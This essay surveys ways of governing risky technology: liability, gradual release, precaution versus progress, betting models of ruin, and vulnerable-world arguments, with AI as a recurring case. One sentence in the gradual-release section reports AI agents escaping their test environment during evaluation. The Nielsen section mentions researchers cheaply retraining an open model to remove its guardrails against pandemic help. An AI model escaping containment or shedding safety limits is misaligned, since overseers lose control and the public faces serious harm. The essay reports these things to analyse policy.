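Liability law makes people pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Suppose a $10,000 guard on a machine would prevent an injury costing $50,000. An employer who has to pay for the injury will want to buy the guard, even if no inspector visits the factory. Crawford credits workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work, with making factories safer. Katzman was surprised that Wildavsky was so critical of America's system of civil lawsuits, because compensation helps people recover from accidents and may make them more willing to accept new technology.

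In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell used four points of comparison to examine when liability works better than rules set in advance.

- **Knowledge.** Liability has an advantage when the people carrying out an activity understand its risks better than regulators do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation has an advantage when the damage could exceed what the injurer owns.
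- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation also has an advantage when injurers could escape being sued, for example because harm takes years to appear or has many possible causes.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is often cheaper to run, because courts have work to do only when harm occurs, while regulators have to supervise everyone.

Shavell concluded that societies will often do best to use both liability and safety regulation. Lawsuits, as he describes them, depend on the same conditions as correcting harms case by case, because a victim can't sue for harm they can't see or trace.

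A firm may cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a plant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. It could halve that chance by spending $50 million a year. If that damage occurred, courts could take everything the firm owned and still recover only 1% of the damage.

| Per year | For society as a whole | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
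| Expected loss without the measure | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected saving from the measure | $500 million | $5 million |
| Saving minus the $50 million cost | $450 million gain | $45 million loss |

The measure saves society ten times what it costs, but the firm would lose money by adopting it. If the possible damage rose to $100 trillion, the firm would make the same calculation, because it still couldn't lose more than $10 billion. Its managers may care about the victims, their reputations or the risk of prison, but liability gives them no financial reason to consider the other 99% of the damage. The firm may know more about the plant than any regulator, which favours liability on Shavell's first point, but it has little financial reason to use that knowledge well.

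Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged more for dangerous plants. But full cover at a fair price would cost this firm $1 billion a year, and the insurer would have to be able to pay a $1 trillion claim. A smaller policy would give the firm and its insurer more reason to prevent losses, but only losses up to the policy's limit.

### Charging for catastrophes before they happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be so large that no court could enforce payment afterwards. He proposes that when a related but smaller accident occurs, courts should make the AI developer compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for having risked the catastrophe. He would also make developers of dangerous systems liable even if they had taken reasonable care,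 and require them to carry insurance.

The plant shows how this might work outside AI. The firm would be unable to pay for almost $1 billion a year of the plant's expected damage. If the plant has a smaller accident every five years on average, a court would have to add about $5 billion in punitive damages to each one to charge the firm for that risk, which the firm could afford once. If the smaller accidents happen every twenty years, the figure is about $20 billion, twice what the firm is worth. The method can charge this firm for the full risk only if smaller accidents happen at least every ten years or so, and it can't charge for the risk at all if a technology causes no smaller accidents before a catastrophe.

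The smaller accidents must also be related to the large one. If a firm can avoid punitive damages by preventing minor leaks, it will spend its money on that, even if the chance of an explosion stays the same. Weil recognises that his proposal works best when the same precautions reduce both kinds of harm.

Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If they were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the damages would be too. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that, under the Constitution, they should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages. If a minor accident at the plant caused $10 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 500 times as large. Weil would change the rule about conduct, but the constitutional limit is harder to change.

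Large penalties can also make it harder to learn from accidents. A firm that faces a $5 billion charge for a minor accident has a strong reason to hide it. Aviation regulators encourage reporting by being lenient, whereas Weil's proposal would discourage honest reporting unless courts also punished concealment severely.

### Current defenders

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give the fullest recent defence of this approach for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations take time to adopt new methods and are especially cautious where mistakes could be dangerous. That would give people time to notice harms and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience over confining powerful AI to a few companies, because they think such limits would be hard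 to enforce and would create single points of failure.

They also doubt that developers can make a model safe on its own, because whether an output is harmful often depends on how someone uses it. A model asked to write a persuasive email may lack the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. An email provider can see other signs of fraud, such as a suspicious link, and may be better placed to stop it.

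Their argument depends on the pace of change, and they have partly acknowledged this. Later in 2025 they wrote a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI advancing extremely fast. Both sides agreed that strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work, would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. They disagreed about how likely that was. Criminals can also adopt a technology quickly even when hospitals and banks adopt it slowly.

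Some AI developers use a similar argument to justify gradual release. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would give people and institutions time to adapt, and let the company learn from experience. It wanted to avoid developers having only one chance to get things right. Gradual release gives people more opportunities to find problems than building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once.

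But gradual release limits harm only if each step is small and the developer can reverse it. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. Some harms also happen before release. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they escaped from their test environment in July 2026. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI accepted that the dangers of releasing systems might one day outweigh the benefits, and said it would then change its plans significantly.

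Crawford supports learning from experience but thinks people should rely on it less than they used to. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he describes how people made cars, drugs and X-ray machines safer by finding the causes of disasters and fixing them. He calls this a reliable path to safety, but says people had to die before anyone took the necessary measures. He sees testing drugs before sale as a form of progress, although he thinks excessive concern about safety has held back nuclear power and delayed medical treatments. For AI, he prefers the cautious, gradual way self-driving cars were introduced to a regulator that demands proof of safety and approves nothing.

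Crawford also argues that people need to do more to anticipate dangers as technology becomes more powerful, even though theory can reveal only some of them. He opposes broad bans on research but accepts narrow or temporary ones. He would consider banning experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, because he thinks the benefits are minor and the risks are large and obvious. One reader of his draft largely agreed with it but objected that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, so the worst risks need the most analysis and planning beforehand.

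## The objection that progress requires breaking some eggs

People who think safety rules have become too strict sometimes say that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The proverb can express at least four different claims.

1. People have to make mistakes in order to learn.
2. A technology can do more good than harm overall, even if it hurts some people.
3. Delay kills people too, and they are harder to see than the victims of accidents.
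4. It is right to sacrifice some people for the benefit of the rest.

Somebody can accept the first three claims and reject the fourth. The philosopher Max More and the physicist Freeman Dyson argued for several of these claims in detail without using the proverb, and neither defended the fourth.

### Learning by acting

More drafted *The Proactionary Principle*, a set of rules for deciding when to restrict a technology, after a conference in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, and wants that person to count the benefits lost as well as the harm prevented. Like Wildavsky, he thinks people learn "by acting" and that a ban takes away the chance to learn. When a technology has mixed effects, he would rather compensate people and repair the damage than ban it.

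More warns that if people had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This is a fair objection to the strictest version he discusses, which would forbid any new technology not scientifically proven harmless. It has less force against the version that Taleb and colleagues propose, which covers only harm that could spread across the world. The injuries X-rays caused could not spread. More acknowledges that there are weaker versions, including some that cover only serious or irreversible harm, but he considers them all inadequate.

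More's own rules are hard to apply to ruin. He would consider a restriction only if the possible harm has both "significant probability and severity". The imaginary technology B has a 1 in 800,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Many people would call that chance insignificant, and they could then dismiss the risk without considering the expected death toll. More also puts immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones, which counts against acting on B. But he puts irreversible harms before temporary ones, which counts in favour. He doesn't explain which rule should take precedence.

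*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a revised version, adds that people who develop technologies have responsibilities, as do people who restrict them. It also recommends setting a date to review each decision. Reviews are useful for restrictions, which a government can lift if the danger turns out to be small, but less useful for the release of something that nobody can take back.

### The people who wait

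In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Berg wrote to Dyson about an article Dyson had published on what is lost by saying no to research. Dyson (1975) replied that the biologists still needed to consider what they would lose by taking precautions, which would be mainly time, flexibility and freedom from bureaucracy rather than money.

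Dyson thought biologists avoided mentioning the people their work might help because they felt it sounded hypocritical to say they worked for the good of humanity. As an outsider, he felt free to mention them. He wrote that the fate of "the starving millions of India" might depend on getting some technique from Berg's experiments in time. For their sake, he thought, people should accept some risks that they would not take merely to satisfy scientific curiosity. He added that "poverty is a more serious threat to human health even than recombinant DNA".

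Berg agreed that people should consider the harm that not acting can cause. But he pointed out that his group had asked for a temporary, voluntary delay, not a ban. He also thought that if an early radiologist had warned colleagues about X-rays, they could have protected themselves without seriously slowing the progress of medicine.

Events mostly supported Berg in this case. The voluntary pause lasted less than a year, though stricter laboratory rules remained for longer, and the crops that did most to relieve hunger in India in those decades came from ordinary breeding. Dyson's general point is still sound. A patient who dies because a new drug came two years late is counted as a victim of the disease, so that harm is harder to notice than an injury from the drug itself, which happens to an identifiable person with a doctor and perhaps a lawyer.

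Suppose a drug would save 5,000 people a year and kill 200 a year through side effects. Two more years of testing would let doctors identify most of the patients at risk and reduce the 200 deaths to 50. The delay would cause 9,600 more deaths, after subtracting the side-effect deaths it avoids. The testing would then prevent 150 deaths a year, so making up for the delay would take 64 years. However, the example assumes that everyone already knows the drug works. Regulators require tests largely to find that out, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients.

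### What strictness has cost

Nuclear power is the most common real example. Some people now argue that campaigners who opposed it in the 1970s and 1980s caused more deaths than they prevented, because countries burned more coal instead. In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, Hannah Ritchie (2020) compared deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

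| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |

The fossil-fuel figures come mainly from Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson's *Electricity generation and health* (2007), which estimated deaths from air pollution around European power stations. Dirtier plants elsewhere probably kill more people. Ritchie's nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and about 2,300 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the stress of evacuation, so precaution contributed to them.

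Critics think she counts too few deaths from Chernobyl, and some estimates of eventual cancer deaths reach 60,000. But nuclear plants had produced nearly 100,000 terawatt-hours by then, so even 60,000 deaths would bring the rate to only about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, about one-fortieth of coal's rate.

The table is better evidence that nuclear power has been safe than that the rules were too strict. Nuclear power has this record partly because regulators were strict, and nobody knows how many people looser rules would have killed. The figures also leave out any contribution that civilian nuclear programmes made to the spread of nuclear weapons, which is how nuclear technology could lead to ruin. Looser rules would not necessarily have made reactors cheaper, either. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that falling productivity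 on building sites and rising indirect costs also made American reactors expensive.

Germany's decision after Fukushima to start closing its nuclear plants early gives more direct evidence. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate how Germany would have produced its electricity if it had kept the plants open. They concluded that coal replaced much of the lost power and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the cost of the phase-out far above even the highest estimates of the benefit from avoiding nuclear accidents and waste. Their answer depends on a model of what would have happened without the closures, and a country that replaced its reactors with wind and solar power would have had a different result.

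Drug approval is a second test. In 1962 the United States began requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in other countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, had refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

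Other researchers noted that drug research became less productive in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found a much steeper decline in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused part, but not all, of the fall.

In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began charging companies fees and used the money to review drugs faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. It estimated that they lost at most about 56,000 years, assuming that the faster reviews were to blame for all the harm from drugs approved in that period and later withdrawn as unsafe.

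*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, rushing to meet deadlines caused harm that an average over all drugs would hide.

The right level of strictness also depends on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighed the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, the best figure was 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

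All these studies concern harms that society can survive and measure. Researchers could compare early with late drug approval because thousands of patients took each drug, and regulators could withdraw the drugs that proved harmful. Nobody can run the same comparison for a technology whose first serious failure would kill everyone.

### Betting less than everything

Some people accept the case against strictness for nuclear power and medicine, but reject it for technologies that could cause ruin. They compare technology to a series of favourable bets. They think society should take such bets readily and accept some losses, but never stake everything.

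The comparison comes from gambling theory. A gambler has a 60% chance of winning each round, and gets back twice her stake if she wins and nothing if she loses. Every dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average, so she maximises her average winnings by betting everything each time. After ten rounds, the average outcome is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times her original money. But she has only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times her original money, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

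The Kelly criterion gives the fraction of her money to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, that fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20% here.

| Share staked each round | Mean after ten rounds | Median | If she loses every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
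| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0 |

The mean keeps rising with the stake because a few enormous wins pull it up. The median, which half of all gamblers would beat, peaks at the Kelly stake in this table. Zvi (2018), a blogger who writes about betting, warns that money stops growing at twice the Kelly stake and tends to shrink beyond it. For money that a gambler can't replace, he treats the Kelly stake as an upper limit and recommends betting a quarter to a half of that amount.

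Most technologies are like the smaller stakes. A reactor accident can ruin a region, and a bad drug can injure thousands of patients, but other regions and patients remain. A technology that could kill everyone is like the 100% stake, even if the odds are much better than 60%.

People disagree about why the Kelly stake is the right one. *The Kelly Criterion*, a set of notes on the subject, quotes Kelly's explanation. He used the logarithm of the gambler's money because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and said this had nothing to do with how much she valued the money. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a critical essay, argues that the best reasons for using the rule do depend on how people value money. On that view, the Kelly stake is best for somebody who gains as much from doubling $1,000 as from doubling $1 million. A gambler who valued every extra dollar equally would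 be right to bet everything.

If Kelly's explanation is right, the rule is about long series of bets, and a society facing a single choice that could ruin it can question whether the rule applies. If the critics are right, the rule also applies to single bets, but only for people who value outcomes the way the rule assumes.

The rule is also too strict to settle real cases. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a strict follower of Kelly would refuse any chance of losing everything, however small. With a 99.9999% chance of winning, she would stake 99.9998% of her money and keep the rest. Society usually can't hold back a small part of itself, and every important technology carries some tiny chance of disaster that nobody has thought of. The betting argument gives a good reason to treat ruin differently from other losses, but it doesn't show how small a chance of ruin has to be before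 people may ignore it.

### Refusing is also a choice about everyone

People who favour developing a dangerous technology reply that society can develop it gradually, test it, and expand it if things go well. A permanent refusal, they argue, gives up the whole benefit at once, including any protection against other causes of ruin. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research organisation, argues that treating risks as infinite makes it harder to compare them, or to accept a small risk that would reduce a larger one.

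Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% chance of ruin each year from pandemics and other causes. A new technology would halve that, but introducing it has a 5% chance of causing ruin immediately. Researchers expect to cut the 5% to 1% with ten years of work.

| Choice | Chance of surviving the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Never introduce it | 81.9% |
| Introduce it now | 86.0% |
| Wait ten years, then introduce it | 88.7% |

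Over a century, waiting gives the best odds, followed by introducing the technology now, and then by refusing it forever. This supports the reply's case against permanent refusal, but the reply is much weaker against a delay that people use to make the technology safer. Developing a technology in small steps, like releasing it gradually, helps only if no single step can cause ruin.

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes society's choice between using a technology that would greatly improve human life but might end civilisation, and doing without it. He compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and seriously ill who could use the money to pay for a cure might reasonably accept. So the right choice depends on both how dangerous the technology is and how bad life would be without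 it.

Baum's main example outside AI is stratospheric geoengineering, which means putting particles high in the atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles would fall out within about five to ten years, so people would have to keep adding more. If a war or pandemic stopped people from doing this, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without the particles. Baum calls this a "double catastrophe", because the warming would hit people who were struggling with the first disaster, and he thinks it might cause human extinction.

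Geoengineering is added protection on a planetary scale, because it controls the warming while the greenhouse gases that cause it stay in the air. But Baum doesn't conclude that people should always refuse it. In some scenarios of extreme global warming, heat and humidity across much of the world's land would sometimes exceed what the human body can survive. People facing that might have good reason to risk geoengineering.

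Baum also lists technologies that offer large benefits without the dilemma, including sustainable design and nuclear fusion power. If one of these can do the same job as a riskier technology, society doesn't need to decide how much risk of ruin to accept. Whether a safer alternative exists may therefore matter more than the exact odds, particularly when nobody can estimate them well.

### Who takes the risk and who benefits

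The argument so far has been about totals, but the fourth claim also requires that some people have the right to sacrifice others. The journalist Walter Duranty used the proverb this way in the *New York Times* in 1933, to defend the Soviet government's methods while millions were starving.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked the idea that progress requires breaking eggs in *A Message to the 21st Century* (2014), which he wrote for a ceremony at the University of Toronto in 1994. The *New York Review of Books* published it after his death. He argued that people who believe in a single true ideal for humanity end up forcing it on others. They break eggs, but the omelette "is not in sight", and eventually they forget about it and "just go on breaking eggs".

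Berlin was writing about politics, and his warning applies to technology only in some cases. It doesn't fit a vaccine that prevents many deaths and causes a few severe reactions, because the benefit has already arrived and doctors can count it as well as the harm. The warning fits better when the harm is happening now and the benefit is only promised for the distant future. It can also apply to people who want to prevent ruin, if they treat that as the one goal that justifies any amount of coercion.

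In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), his book on the ethics of technology, the philosopher Hans Jonas accepted that people can't act without risking some of other people's interests. But he argued that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. His one partial exception was that a leader might risk everything to save a nation from destruction, but never to improve a life that is already tolerable.

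Jonas's distinction would rule out risking ruin for faster economic growth. It gives less guidance when both choices carry a chance of ruin, as in the table above, because people then can't avoid gambling with humanity's existence and can only choose the smaller gamble. Much then depends on whether a technology is really a rescue or only an improvement, and its supporters have an obvious reason to call it a rescue.

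In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that the right has exceptions, since otherwise hardly anyone could do anything. He allows an exposure only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for instance, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel by road. It isn't enough for the total benefit to exceed the total harm if one group takes the risk and another gets the benefit.

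This condition makes the second claim fairer. A chemical company can't justify endangering a village just because its customers gain. It might justify a small risk if the villagers also benefit, have a say in the decision and are compensated for any harm. A technology that could cause ruin has more trouble meeting the condition. It endangers billions of people who have no say, including many who would gain little. Future generations can't consent, and compensation is impossible.

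### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) calculated when people should accept some risk of extinction in exchange for growth. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society chooses how long to use it before turning it off for good.

If a society uses AI for T years, consumption grows by a factor of e^(0.1T) and the chance of survival is e^(−0.01T). The best time to stop is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% / 1% = 10. Jones values a year of life today at about six years of consumption. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this value rises until it reaches 10.

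How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of extra consumption | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |

Under the first assumption, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Under the second assumption, it should stop within five years. Even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth more valuable than it is now under the second assumption, so people should never accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction to get it.

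The first row uses the same logarithm as the Kelly criterion, yet it leads to a very bold choice because Jones gives extinction a value of zero, which enough wealth can outweigh, while the Kelly criterion treats losing everything as infinitely bad. Neither model can show which value is correct, because that is a judgement about how bad extinction is.

Jones found one exception to the caution in the second row. If AI also led to cures that greatly reduced death rates, people could reasonably accept a much larger risk of extinction, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. His example also assumes that society can turn AI off at any time and that doing so ends the risk. People would have much less flexibility with a technology they couldn't withdraw.

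The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) developed the argument about longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it.

In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence made everyone as unlikely to die in a given year as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Developing it would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 42 years.

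Bostrom's fuller models include progress in safety. In many of them, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use, so he doesn't conclude that developers should rush regardless. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. By a rough calculation, if the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay must lower that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points to save more people alive today than it loses. A reduction that large might be easy to achieve when safety research is new and making fast progress, and much harder later.

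The result depends on counting only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might live in the future and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On that view, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He deliberately excluded future people from the 2026 paper, so the two conclusions are consistent, but readers who care about those people can't treat the later result as a complete answer.

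The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can weigh the odds and refuse the operation. A young, healthy person may reasonably want to wait for a safer one, while someone who is dying may want it tomorrow. Superintelligence would expose all of them to the same risk at the same time, whenever its developers decided to go ahead. And the comparison works only if nothing less dangerous could extend life as much.

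### Which claims hold, and for what kind of harm

The claim that people learn from mistakes is largely right for harms that society can repair, though they can often learn the same lesson from a test or a warning without anyone getting hurt. For ruin, they can learn only from smaller failures that have no chance of growing into the large one. An engineer can blow up a prototype in an empty field, but there is nowhere isolated to test a technology that could affect the whole world.

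The claim about total benefits is also often true when harms can be repaired, and people can check it for each technology. Coal fails badly compared with nuclear power, while faster drug reviews seem to have done more good than harm. When ruin is possible, there is no record to check, and the answer depends on guesses about probability and on whether future generations count. The average outcome may also be favourable even when the chance of losing everything is high, as it is for the gambler.

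The claim about delay holds up best of the four. People who die waiting for a technology matter as much as people who die from it, whether or not ruin is possible. Supporters of strict safety should therefore count them and look for ways to make a technology safe sooner. But counting them doesn't automatically favour speed, because a delay that reduces the chance of ruin enough protects those same people, as well as everyone born later.

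The claim about sacrifice fails as a general rule even for limited harms, because a large total benefit doesn't by itself give anyone the right to injure others. Society can better justify many everyday risks by sharing the dangers and benefits fairly and compensating people who get hurt. In the case of ruin, the claim fails on its own terms, since nobody would be left to benefit from the sacrifice.

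## The view that the danger lies outside any single system

A company that designs its product to be incapable of large-scale harm can't control what other people build from the same knowledge. This matters little with ordinary products. A firm that sells heaters that can't catch fire makes its customers safer, even if a competitor's heaters can. But if a laboratory builds an organism that can't survive outdoors, its precautions protect nobody from another laboratory's organism that can. Some people therefore focus on controlling who can obtain dangerous technology and helping everyone else withstand it.

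### Fire and matches

In the text of his talk *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) starts from knowledge rather than machines. Knowing how a virus spreads or evades the immune system is neither good nor bad in itself. Doctors need to control both properties to use viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and someone who can weaken such a property can often strengthen it. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and Nielsen finds it hard to see how people could have had one without the other. He concludes that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", though he admits that this is a rule of thumb.

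Developers can add guardrails, which are restrictions that stop a system from helping with dangerous requests, but other people can remove them. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available language model to give much more help with pandemic agents. Guardrails also depend on agreement about which knowledge is too dangerous, as Nielsen argued in an earlier talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025). Armies, companies and open-source programmers probably won't reach that agreement, whereas people who want a system to understand biology as well as possible don't need it, because their goal is fixed.

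Nielsen would therefore protect the world around the system, as societies do with fire. They rely on building codes, fire-resistant materials, detectors and fire brigades rather than on changing matches. He writes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014.

That figure is too high. His source is a study by engineers at the University at Buffalo, who estimated the total cost of fires in buildings at $328.5 billion. Building Design+Construction's *Total cost of structural fires in U.S. reached $328.5 billion in 2014* reports that $55.4 billion of this came from losses such as deaths, injuries and destroyed property. The other $273.1 billion paid for fire protection in new buildings, fire departments, insurance and similar expenses. Insurance mostly spreads losses instead of preventing them, so spending on safety was even lower, although University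 at Buffalo (2017) notes that the study left out some costs, such as improving fire protection in existing buildings. Nielsen's point still holds, since Americans spent about five times as much on managing fire as they lost to it.

The cost of structural fires has also fallen relative to national output. University at Buffalo's *The total cost of structural fires in the United States is…* (2017) puts it at 7.6% of output in 1980 and 1.9% in 2014. The 1980 figure seems to come from dividing a cost in 2014 dollars by output in 1980 dollars. With both in the same dollars, it would be about 3%, so the fall to 1.9% would still be substantial.

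The comparison with fire has some weaknesses. Manufacturers did change matches. Safety matches light only on a prepared strip, and American regulators have required child-resistant lighters since 1994. These designs prevent accidents but not arson, so they fit Nielsen's argument about deliberate misuse better than his claim about matches. Much of a fire code also applies inherently safer design to the building instead of the match, for example through brick walls, which can't burn.

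The more serious difference is that fires stay local. Neighbouring towns could send help, and people wrote fire codes after watching buildings and whole cities burn, whereas defences against ruin would have to work the first time.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple procedure by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examined what would follow if such a procedure existed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

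Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this in the 1930s might ban nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work out the reason. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make, and he thinks humanity was lucky that they are.

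The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
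- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This threshold is well short of ruin. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it's true.

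The danger depends heavily on how many people could follow the recipe. The table is based on an assumed 1 in 10 million chance that each of them will do so in any year.

| People able to do it | Chance that somebody does in a given year | Chance that nobody does for a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.005% |

Nobody knows the real probability, but in this model, giving a hundred times fewer people access to a recipe reduces the risk as much as making everyone a hundred times less likely to use it. Governments usually find it easier to restrict materials than to change people's motives.

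Nielsen thinks people should ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though doing so took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

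A recipe's danger also depends on its surroundings. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. The atmosphere would smother ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and a hot enough spark, with a little oxygen, might start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, so this is only an illustration. The same spark would be harmless on most of the Earth. People can often change the surroundings, for example by vaccinating a population before a virus arrives.

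### Collapse without a culprit

In Bostrom's main example, one terrible invention causes the damage. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that harmless or useful technologies could together also bring down civilisation, because they come to depend on one another. If a system needs all of its 100 parts to work, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that the system fails that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

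A farm once needed a family, draught animals and a blacksmith, and the family could borrow from neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a fault in one can affect many farms at once. Firms can't always see what they depend on. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had been buying from it.

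Manheim expects firms to spend too little on resilience because, as with liability, none of them can lose more than it owns. He doesn't regard collapse as certain. The hypothesis requires that people can't go back to simpler technology, that failures are rare enough for dependence to build up unnoticed, and that failures then spread or share a cause. Engineers have designed computer networks to be resilient, and could do the same elsewhere.

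If Manheim is right, experts could approve every technology separately and still miss the danger. Better policing wouldn't help either, since nobody intends harm. He favors more research into technologies that make society resilient, which is close to what Wildavsky wanted.

### Defences, scarce inputs and monitoring

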